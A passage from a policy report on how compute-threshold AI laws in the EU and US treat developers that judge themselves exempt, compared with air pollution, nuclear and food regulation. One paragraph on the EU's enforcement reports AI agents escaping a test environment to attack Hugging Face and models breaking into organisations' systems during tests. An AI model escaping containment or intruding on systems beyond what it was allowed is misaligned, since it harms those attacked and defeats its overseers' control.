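The missing summary matters more to the public than to regulators. An authority can still request the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant or a journalist will see only which condition the provider chose, and will find it hard to tell whether the provider assessed the system carefully. Removing the list of countries may create work for the authorities, since an official in Portugal, for example, could not tell from the entry whether anyone offers the system there.

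The register also depends on providers recognising that Annex III applies to them. It will not include a company that never considers the question or one that decides its product falls outside the listed areas. Registration helps identify companies that claim the exemption openly, but someone still has to look for the others.

There is no experience yet of how this works, because the amendments postponed the rules on systems in the listed areas, including Article 6(3) and (4), until 2 December 2027.

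### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to decide on contested classifications since 2 August 2025, but its power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models began a year later. It can now also order corrective measures, including withdrawing a model from the market.

Within weeks, the Commission used the power to demand information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The later date may be that of the announcement, since 29 August was a Saturday and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

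Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and how providers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties.

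The safety questions followed two disclosures. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that in mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

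By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission had not named the companies, and receiving a request did not in itself mean that a company had broken the law. The Commission does not appear to have imposed any fine under these powers by early December, and no decision on a contested classification has become public. It is therefore impossible to say how strictly the Commission applies its test, or whether any provider has tried to meet it.

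Campaigners had hoped for a forceful start. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official told the same reporter that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Information requests fit both approaches, since they can either settle a question or lead to a formal investigation.

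The Commission's power over older models is also limited, because providers that put a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The later deadline applies to the models on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, if their developers offered them in the EU before 2 August 2025.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Commission has asked companies to prove that they are below 10^25 FLOP. That would be harder than its requests about training data. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, so officials could look for companies that had not done so and write to them. A provider below the compute threshold has no corresponding document to publish, so officials can't identify companies to question by checking whether one is missing.

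Outside tips may sometimes fill that gap. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. An employee who knows how many chips a run used could give the AI Office a reason to investigate that no public source would provide.

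The Commission could also ask for more in its guidelines, for example that providers close to the threshold submit their estimates. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology makes this necessary, but the July 2025 text still appears to be the current version. A revision could clarify what the Commission expects, but a binding duty to keep or submit an estimate would need a basis in the Act itself.

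## United States: federal reporting, three state laws and the FRONTIER Act

Under American laws that use a threshold of 10^26 operations, each developer decides whether it is covered, though a court may later disagree. No official has the job of classifying models, whereas in the EU the European Commission does. A company is covered once it has started training a large enough model, even if no one has noticed. These laws place many requirements on companies that accept they are covered, but almost none on a company that concludes it is not.

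### Federal reporting in 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began on 26 January 2024 with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. Because BIS chose the recipients, a company that thought it was below the threshold would presumably have had to say so in writing.

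In September 2024 BIS proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have required a company to email the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

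The document is inconsistent about whether companies with nothing to report had to tell BIS. Under its introduction, covered persons with no relevant activities were to affirm that every quarter. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the rule the same way. But "covered persons" included every American citizen, permanent resident and organisation, so on a literal reading all of them would have had to write to BIS every quarter.

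The text of the rule was much narrower. A company had to send an affirmation only in the seven quarters after a quarter in which it had notified BIS of a relevant activity. A company that reported a training run on 15 April 2025 and had no other relevant activity would have sent seven of these emails, the last in January 2027. A company that wrongly estimated its only large run at 9 × 10^25 operations would not have notified BIS, so it would never have had to send an affirmation.

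The affirmation was a bare statement, and the proposed rule did not require a company to keep the calculation behind it. BIS had the legal authority to ask for more but chose to use only the power to demand information. The proposal rested on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the president require companies to keep records and allow inspections of their books and premises.

The rule would also have covered hardware. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and sufficiently fast internal connections would have had to report it, whatever its intended use. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The reports would have given BIS a list of companies with enough hardware to cross the training threshold in a month, which it could have compared with the list of companies that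 had reported such runs. A developer that rented its chips would not have been on the hardware list, although BIS could have asked the cluster's owner about its customers.

BIS took comments on the rule until 11 October 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. BIS does not appear to have revived the rule since.

### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (a "large frontier developer") must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

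The law does not create a register of developers or require any company to file a compute figure. The report that accompanies a new model covers matters such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but not how much compute went into it. If a developer removes information from its published documents, it must keep that information for five years, but the law requires it to retain nothing else. A company that decides the law does not apply to it publishes no such documents and does not have to keep the calculation behind that decision.

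SB 53 covers only broadly trained, general models, so a company could also decide that its model is exempt because it is too specialised. Suppose the company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that controls robots. A regulator might object that a robot able to do most household jobs is fairly general. Chip logs would not settle the disagreement, yet the company does not have to write down its reasoning. The 2024 federal proposal avoided this problem by applying to any AI training run above the threshold.

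If California's Attorney General suspects that a company has wrongly treated itself as not covered by SB 53, the state can sue, and the Attorney General can use a general subpoena power to seek whatever records the company happened to keep. The state would have to prove that the training run exceeded 10^26 operations. It would also have to prove the company's revenue, because SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing and face no penalty under the law.

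An employee's report could give the state a reason to investigate. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger to the public, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who operate the cluster are more likely to know how many chips a run used and for how long. The protection also applies only if the company is a frontier developer, which is the point in dispute. An engineer who reported a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have no protection under SB 53 if the run turned out to have used 9.5 × 10^25. California's general whistleblower statute fills much of this gap because it protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they are wrong.

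### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Each of those laws adds something that SB 53 lacks.

New York's RAISE Act adds a register of large frontier developers. The state has opened registration, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will also have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and may be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, identified large developers by their spending on compute. Later amendments brought the definitions close to California's.

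The registration statement appears to cover a company's identity, owners and contacts, but not its training compute. Officials can still compare the register with the companies known to be training large models. If one of those companies is missing, it may be below the compute threshold, below the revenue threshold or breaking the law, and it does not have to file anything to explain which.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor may well discover that a covered company has misjudged one of its models, but a company that considers itself outside the law will not hire an auditor.

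Ziosi describes the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The guide lists which companies the law should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing it.

Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions. It could propose a different threshold, but the Legislature would have to enact it. The department does not decide whether a particular company is covered.

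### The disagreement over who is covered

Early commentators on SB 53 disagreed about whether it applied to any existing model. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, wrote that no model met the law's threshold, while the Carnegie Endowment reported estimates that a few did. Neither could check, since the developers had not published their figures.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule was not much more precise. It put the number of companies above its thresholds for models and clusters at "between zero and 15", even though the department had already legally required developers to answer a survey. The range may be so wide partly because the survey answers were confidential. Readers could not tell from the rule whether it would apply to all the main AI companies or to none.

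More recent growth in compute has put the leading companies' models clearly above the threshold. The public estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, for example, would have to be ten times too high for the model to fall below it. The doubtful cases are now companies some way behind the leaders. Estimates from test scores are so rough that a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 could easily have been trained with 7 × 10^25, which would put it outside all three state laws, or with 3 × 10^26, which would put it inside them.

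### Two disputes about OpenAI

A company can use the word "frontier" to decide what it should disclose about a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

SB 53 did not exist yet, so this broke no law. OpenAI was using its own sense of the term, which had no published numerical definition. If SB 53 had been in force, OpenAI would have had to ask whether training the model took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how the model compared with the company's best. OpenAI has not disclosed how many operations the training took, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed that threshold.

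The second dispute arose under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group read the framework as requiring any model with that rating to have protections against it acting contrary to its developer's intentions.

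OpenAI replied that those protections were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests and experts' judgement indicated this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

The Midas Project disputed how OpenAI had applied its own framework, and did not have to show that the law covered the company. It could make its case because OpenAI had published both the framework and an account of the model's tests. A group that suspected a company of understating its training compute would usually have no such documents to compare.

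### The White House's request for early access

FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that in June 2026 the White House issued an executive order asking for voluntary early access to AI models so that officials could examine them. Two days later, two members of the House of Representatives published a draft law with mandatory duties.

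A voluntary review can be useful when a developer wants the government's help in finding dangerous flaws in its model. It is less useful for checking which developers should be covered, because a developer that declines a request does not have to prove that its model is too small or too weak to need a review.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote the June draft, called the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The provisions on the most powerful models became the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

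The bill has three tiers. All three require a company to have a model above 10^26 operations, and the upper two also depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
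| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but earned only $20 million would be in the lowest tier. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or an entry in the register. If it used its model only internally, it would have few duties beyond reporting critical incidents.

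The bill's definitions leave some doubt about when a company first becomes covered. The bill covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 53, it does not mention how much compute the developer intends to use. A developer that had used 0.9 × 10^26 operations of a planned 1.5 × 10^26 could therefore argue that it did not have a frontier model yet. A court might well reject that argument, because it would make the words "initiated the training of" almost pointless.

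A new official in the Commerce Department, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to review it at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take account of improvements in algorithms, but those are a reason to lower the threshold, which only Congress could do.

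### Registration, audits and the evidence they leave

Large frontier developers would have to file a disclosure statement with the Under Secretary and renew it every year. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its models or the compute used to train them. The Under Secretary would publish the names of the companies that had filed.

The financial tests would make this list somewhat easier to check than a list based on compute alone. Publicly traded companies publish accounts, and private ones often announce how much they have raised, so officials could draw up their own list of companies that had probably spent $1 billion on AI in three years and write to those missing from the register. But the bill does not give the Under Secretary an express power to demand records from a company that denies being covered.

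The bill's audit provisions are strong, but they apply only to companies that are already covered. An auditor of a large frontier developer would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary to judge whether the developer had followed its framework. Because the framework must apply to every frontier model the company has, an auditor could ask why a model had been left out, and examine the compute calculation if the company said the model was too small. The bill does not require auditors to do this or to include compute in their report.

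The developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect trade secrets but leave most of the underlying evidence with the developer. For these audits, the bill would require the developer to keep only the report, for as long as it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterward. That rule would not cover the logs the auditor read.

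Record retention is better in the top tier, where both the developer and the verifier would have to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see all of these records unredacted on request. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check an earlier finding.

The penalty clause for that tier seems to omit the recordkeeping duty by mistake. Developers can be fined for violating the subsections it lists. The list includes (k), which lets state attorneys general ask to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers, but omits (l), which requires developers to keep records. Under the clause as written, a very large developer that destroyed its assessment records would face no civil penalty, although the Attorney General could still seek a court order to make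 it comply.

### A developer that says it is outside the bill

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that wrongly treated itself as below 10^26 operations and released a model without the required report could owe up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. The bill has a defence for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith in a published report, but none for an honest error about whether the law applied. The April 2024 version of California's SB 1047 was less strict, because it protected developers that promptly reported their mistakes.

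Strict penalties encourage companies to calculate carefully before a run, but without such protection they also encourage companies to stay silent about mistakes they find later. Requiring companies to keep the original calculation and its assumptions would make those mistakes harder to hide. The bill does not require this of companies outside its scope.

The July bill also offers little help to an employee who wants to report a mistaken compute total. The June draft contained whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the July bill has no section on them. Members of the public could send the Under Secretary confidential reports about critical safety incidents, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but a mistaken compute total does not fit the definition of such an incident.

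The emergency powers are the only part of the bill under which an official might be the first to decide a question of coverage. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order suspending the development or use of a frontier model that appeared to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A developer could request a hearing before the Secretary, who would have to show adequate evidence for the order. Courts could review the order while it was in effect only on constitutional grounds.

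A developer that believed its model was below the threshold would therefore have to obey the order while making its case to the Secretary, or ignore the order and risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day. A developer with a clear log could quickly show that the Secretary had no authority over its model. If there were no such log, the Secretary might struggle to establish that authority.

### Pre-emption and the bill's prospects

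The July text would also limit what states could do about missing records. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reporting. Those disclosures include information about a model's training where it relates to assessing catastrophic risks, so the text would probably bar a state from requiring developers to file their compute totals for that purpose.

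The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes this ban as matched to the functions that the bill takes over, but the match is poor for developers near the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill's duties apply only to companies with a model above that threshold, while its ban protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A company whose largest model used 8 × 10^25 operations would not have to tell the federal government how it calculated that figure, and a state might be unable to ask.

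A state could perhaps require developers to keep their calculations without filing them, because the ban concerns disclosure and does not mention retention. The state might then have trouble getting access to them. State whistleblower protections would probably survive, since the bill restricts rules about what developers disclose and does not mention reports by their employees.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bill's ban into a minimum standard, leaving stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build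 their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and also to the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the parts of the original package might reach a vote as a single bill in December. That now looks unlikely. If the bill is not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

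None of the reported changes would require developers to record or file their compute totals, but the minimum standard would let California or New York add that requirement without waiting for Congress.

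## Companies that exempt themselves in air pollution, nuclear and food law

American regulators have long let companies decide for themselves whether certain rules apply to them. Factory owners judge whether a construction project will add enough pollution to need a permit. Nuclear operators judge whether they may alter a plant without approval, and food companies judge whether a new ingredient is safe enough to skip official review. Some of these companies must keep a detailed file on their decision and others don't have to keep any record, so their experience can help show what an AI law should require of developers.

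### The "reasonable possibility" rule in air pollution

New Source Review, a permit programme under the Clean Air Act, applies to large sources of air pollution such as refineries and power plants. Before making a "major modification" to a plant, the owner must get a permit and install pollution controls. Owners can save a lot of money by concluding that a project is not major.

In 2002 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) changed how owners reach that conclusion. An owner now compares the plant's past emissions with its projected emissions after the project. The projection leaves out any increase that the plant could have accommodated without the project and that is unrelated to it, such as emissions from extra production to meet growing demand. The project may need a permit if the remaining increase reaches a set level, which is 40 tons a year for some pollutants.

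Under the 2002 rule, an owner that projected less than a significant increase in emissions had to keep records only if it still saw a "reasonable possibility" of a significant one, a phrase EPA did not define. An owner that saw no such possibility could discard the data behind its projection and did not have to record the plant's later emissions.

Several states and environmental groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided *New York v. EPA* in 2005 (opinion on FindLaw). The judges accepted that a plant with little chance of a significant emissions increase might reasonably keep fewer records. But they objected that EPA could not tell which plants those were, because an owner who wrongly judged an increase unlikely would have no more records on file than one who judged correctly.

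EPA pointed to its history of vigorous enforcement. The judges did not doubt that the agency was willing to sue polluters, but it had not explained how it would prove a violation by an owner that had kept no data. EPA's lawyer argued that officials could always inspect a plant or demand information, but conceded that nothing in the rulemaking record showed how they would get data that the owner had not kept. The court replied that "even inherent authority depends on evidence".

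EPA also argued that inspectors could use reports that plants already filed for other purposes, such as operating permits under Title V of the Clean Air Act. The court found that EPA had not explained how anyone could trace a plant's reported emissions to a particular project. State permit programmes might fill the gap, but a state could choose to keep the weak federal standard.

EPA's remaining argument was that most plants had kept even fewer records before 2002. The court answered that those plants had used a different test, which assumed that a plant would run at its maximum after a project, so officials had no forecast to check. Power companies could already use forecasts then, but they had to send officials at least five years of data to show that the forecasts were accurate.

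The missing records were a bigger problem because the forecasts left owners so much room for judgement. An owner could underestimate emissions from malfunctions, or attribute too much of an increase to growing demand, and conclude that a significant increase was not reasonably possible. Without records, officials could not tell whether that conclusion was reasonable.

The court sent the rule back to EPA and told the agency either to explain the standard properly or to replace it with one it could support. The court did not order EPA to make every plant keep records.

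### EPA's numerical trigger

EPA replied with a final rule in the Federal Register (2007) that set a numerical threshold for the previously undefined phrase "reasonable possibility." A reasonable possibility now exists if the projected emissions increase is at least half the level that counts as significant. Commenters had warned that owners could abuse the exclusion for emissions from growing demand, so EPA added a second test that includes those emissions.

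For a pollutant with a significant level of 40 tons a year, the rule works as follows.

| Increase the owner projects | Records of the project and calculation | Records of emissions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to just under 40 tons from the project | Yes | Yes, for 5 or 10 years |
| Under 20 tons from the project, but 20 or more with demand growth included | Yes | No |
| Under 20 tons even with demand growth included | No | No |

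EPA gives the example of an owner that expects emissions to rise by 60 tons and attributes 50 of them to demand. That leaves 10 tons attributed to the project, so it needs no permit. But the full 60 tons exceeds the 20-ton threshold for keeping records, so the owner must keep a description of the project, the figures it used, and an explanation of why it excluded the 50 tons. An inspector who doubts the explanation can investigate whether the project caused some of those 50 tons.

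The agency reasoned that this would add little burden, because an owner relying on the exclusion has already done the calculation and only needs to keep it. It also argued that projects below the trigger are so small that an error is unlikely to put them over the significant level. If a project did exceed that level, officials could start from other evidence, including continuous monitors in smokestacks, annual emissions reports, business records and state permit files.

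New Jersey challenged the new rule too, arguing that nobody independently checks an owner's conclusion that a project falls below the trigger, and that the other records do not contain enough information to check a particular project. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *State of New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2021). It held that EPA had to weigh better compliance against the cost of collecting data and give a reasoned explanation, but did not have to achieve perfect compliance. The court found that even if the other records were poor substitutes, New Jersey had not shown that EPA's choice was arbitrary. One judge dissented because he thought the state had no right to sue, but he agreed that its challenge lacked merit.

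The numerical trigger is a clear improvement because owners and inspectors can both tell what the rule requires. It is particularly good at catching honest mistakes, since an owner whose forecast is moderately wrong will usually have records. It is less effective against dishonest forecasts, because an owner that falsely projects 19 tons, with demand growth included, has no federal duty to keep the calculation. The court identified much the same problem in 2005.

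A 2020 rule made clear that owners could subtract an emissions reduction in one part of a project from an increase in another when deciding whether the project was significant. Environmental groups feared that owners would claim reductions that never happened. EPA (2024) proposed extending the recordkeeping duties to any owner that relied on such a reduction.

EPA withdrew the proposal in July 2025. In the withdrawal notice, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2025), the agency agreed with commenters that the burden outweighed the "theoretical benefits" and that it had offered no examples or empirical evidence of insufficient records. An agency should have some evidence before it imposes a burden, but this kind is hard to collect, because no one can cite a violation that went undiscovered for lack of records. The 2007 trigger appears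 to remain in force. EPA (2026) has since proposed new definitions of when construction begins, which is a separate question.

### Nuclear plants: a written evaluation for each change

A nuclear plant's safety analysis report describes the plant and explains why it is safe. Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator may change what the report describes without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications in the plant's licence and does not meet any of eight criteria.

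The operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that meets any of the eight criteria. Four cover changes that would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either. Two cover changes that could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The last two cover changes to the design limits for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and departures from the methods of analysis used to show that the plant is safe.

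If every answer is no, the operator can go ahead, but it must keep a written evaluation explaining why no amendment was necessary. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, which may be decades later, and records of tests and changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of its evaluation. According to the NRC, this report is usually a few pages long.

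Under the air pollution rule, an inspector has to guess which exemptions an operator has claimed. The periodic report solves this problem with little extra work. The operator lists its exemptions, and the inspector can ask for the full file on any change that looks doubtful. The operator still doesn't have to wait for permission to make a change.

However, the regulation defines a "change" as a modification that affects how equipment performs its intended function, or affects the evaluation showing that it will do so. Based on the text alone, an operator that decides a modification has no such effect does not have to answer the eight questions or list the modification in its report.

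A company can also document its judgement and still be wrong. Around 2010, Southern California Edison used section 50.59 to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre plant without a licence amendment. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and the company shut down the reactor. Inspectors later found premature wear in both units, which the NRC blamed on vibration caused by design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant closed permanently in 2013.

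The NRC's inspector general concluded that more rigorous oversight might have prevented the problem, Utility Dive reports. A former NRC official told investigators that the company should have sought an amendment, and that a review might have revealed the flaw. These judgments were made in hindsight, and reviewers could have missed the flaw too, but the case shows that a regulator must read the evaluations critically while there is still time to act. The NRC responded by clarifying its guidance on section 50.59 and giving its staff more training in reviewing how operators use it, according to its *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015).

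The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal published in July 2026, would give operators more freedom. They could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase in accidents or malfunctions is minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without the NRC review that is currently required, provided they adopted an acceptable programme for checking their computer models. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Neither change concerns the duty to keep a written evaluation, which would become more important if operators had more to decide.

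### Food ingredients: safety decisions the regulator may never see

Food law is the loosest of the three. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before using a new food additive. But the law does not count a substance as an additive if qualified experts generally recognise it as safe for its intended use. Congress had familiar ingredients such as vinegar and salt in mind, but the exception also covers new substances with adequate scientific evidence of their safety, which ordinarily includes published studies.

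A company can decide for itself that an ingredient meets this standard. Under a rule the FDA completed in 2016, it may send the agency a notice explaining its conclusion, but it does not have to. A company that sends a notice can ask the FDA to stop evaluating it, for instance after officials raise difficult questions, and may still sell the ingredient if the company still believes that experts consider the ingredient safe. In 2021 a federal judge in New York upheld the voluntary system against a challenge from consumer and environmental groups.

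Nobody knows how many ingredients have entered the food supply this way. Researchers at the Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2011 that companies had made about 1,000 such decisions without telling the FDA. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched trade publications and company websites and found 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on the market without a notice to the FDA. That count includes only chemicals the companies had advertised. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended requiring companies to give the FDA basic information about each decision.

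The FDA can still act once it learns of an ingredient. In 2009 it asked nearly 30 makers of alcoholic drinks containing caffeine for their evidence that the combination was safe. A year later it warned four of them that the caffeine was an unsafe additive. The agency could identify the drinks because their makers openly sold them as caffeinated. An obscure flavouring would have been harder to identify, because a label may list it only as "natural flavor".

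In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies deciding in private that their ingredients are safe. The government's regulatory agenda that September included a planned proposal to require companies to notify the FDA of these decisions. A bill before New York's legislature in its 2025–26 session would require companies to disclose the safety evidence for ingredients they had not reported to the FDA. Mandatory notices would show the agency which ingredients companies had cleared for themselves, but it would need enough staff to examine the notices.

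### What an inspector can find afterwards

The three regimes leave an inspector in quite different positions.

| Regime | What the company must keep | What it must tell the regulator | What an inspector can still examine without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, at or above the trigger | The projection and its explanation; often later emissions too | Power plants report in advance in most cases; other plants report if emissions rise significantly and differ from the projection | Current emissions and records kept for other purposes |
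| Air pollution, below the trigger | Nothing specific under federal rules | Nothing specific under this rule | The same |
| Nuclear | A written evaluation of each change | A summary at least every 24 months | The altered plant |
| Food | Nothing that it must file or register | Nothing, unless it chooses to | The product, and published studies |

Food companies can operate with so little paperwork partly because outsiders can examine their products. A laboratory can buy a packet of food and test it years after the company decided that an ingredient was safe. It needs to know what to look for, but it does not need the company's cooperation. The published science should also be available to anyone who wants to dispute the decision.

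Air pollution is a harder case because an inspector can measure what a plant emits today but not what it emitted before a project. To show that the project increased emissions, the inspector needs earlier figures and a way to separate the project's effects from those of growing demand. This is why the D.C. Circuit cared so much about records, even though smokestacks are easy to find and monitor.

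Training compute resembles the plant's past emissions more than its present ones, because it can't be measured once the training run ends. The best evidence of the run's size is then in the developer's own logs. The finished model is much weaker evidence, even with access to its weights, because training the same model on three times as much data takes about three times the compute but produces a file of the same size. Test scores give only a rough indication of compute, as Epoch AI's estimates showed.

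Nuclear and air pollution regulators also know whom to inspect, because every nuclear operator has a licence and large polluters have operating permits whether or not they plan a project. An AI developer that considers itself below a threshold may have no dealings with the regulator. In that respect it is more like a food company that hasn't reported an ingredient, except that outsiders can't test the developer's product to check whether it is below the threshold.

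### Traces outside the developer's logs

A large training run leaves evidence even if the developer deletes its logs. A run of 10^26 operations occupies many thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months. Somebody sold those chips, a utility supplied the electricity, and a developer that rented its computers has invoices from a cloud company. Other businesses hold much of this evidence, have their own reasons to keep it, and might be unwilling to falsify it. A regulator with the power to demand these records could often tell that a developer was lying about a very large run.

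EPA made a similar argument in 2005 about the reports that plants file under permit programmes, and the court's answer applies here too. An electricity bill shows that a data centre was busy, but not what work it was doing. The same chips may have trained one large model or several small ones, or answered customers' questions. A cloud invoice is better evidence because it at least separates one customer's use from another's, but a developer that owns its data centre may not have such an invoice.

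Purchase and power records are also least helpful close to a threshold. Suppose they show that a developer's chips could have performed at most 3 × 10^26 operations during the months of a run. If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, they performed 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. If they averaged 40%, they performed 1.2 × 10^26, which is above it. Any other work the chips did in those months would lower the run's total. Only records of the run itself would show whether it crossed the threshold.

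Outside traces are therefore useful for checking a developer's records, but they can't adequately replace them. The 2021 decision shows that a court may accept imperfect substitutes if an agency gives good reasons, so an AI regulator might not have to require records from every developer. It could copy EPA's trigger and require them only for runs estimated at half the threshold or more, which in the United States would be 5 × 10^25 operations. If a developer estimated its run at just under 5 × 10^25 and was 30% too low, the run would have used about 7 × 10^25 operations, still safely below the 10^26 threshold. Like the air pollution rule, this trigger would handle honest errors well, but a developer that deliberately understated its compute to stay below the trigger would not have to keep any records.

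The case for a lower trigger is stronger for AI than it was for factories. EPA had to consider thousands of ordinary construction projects, many of them small repairs and improvements, and officials could continue to monitor the plants' emissions. Far fewer companies train models near 10^26 operations, and their computers log usage automatically. EPA observed that keeping a finished calculation adds little burden, and that is even more true for these companies.

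## Counting the compute of one training run

A rule requiring developers to keep their compute calculations works only if someone else can check them. Two honest engineers can get different totals for the same training run, because they may measure it differently or disagree about which work belongs to it. The example below and its variations are invented. In the example, the total exceeds the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the developer counts one particular stage of the work.

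### Two formulas

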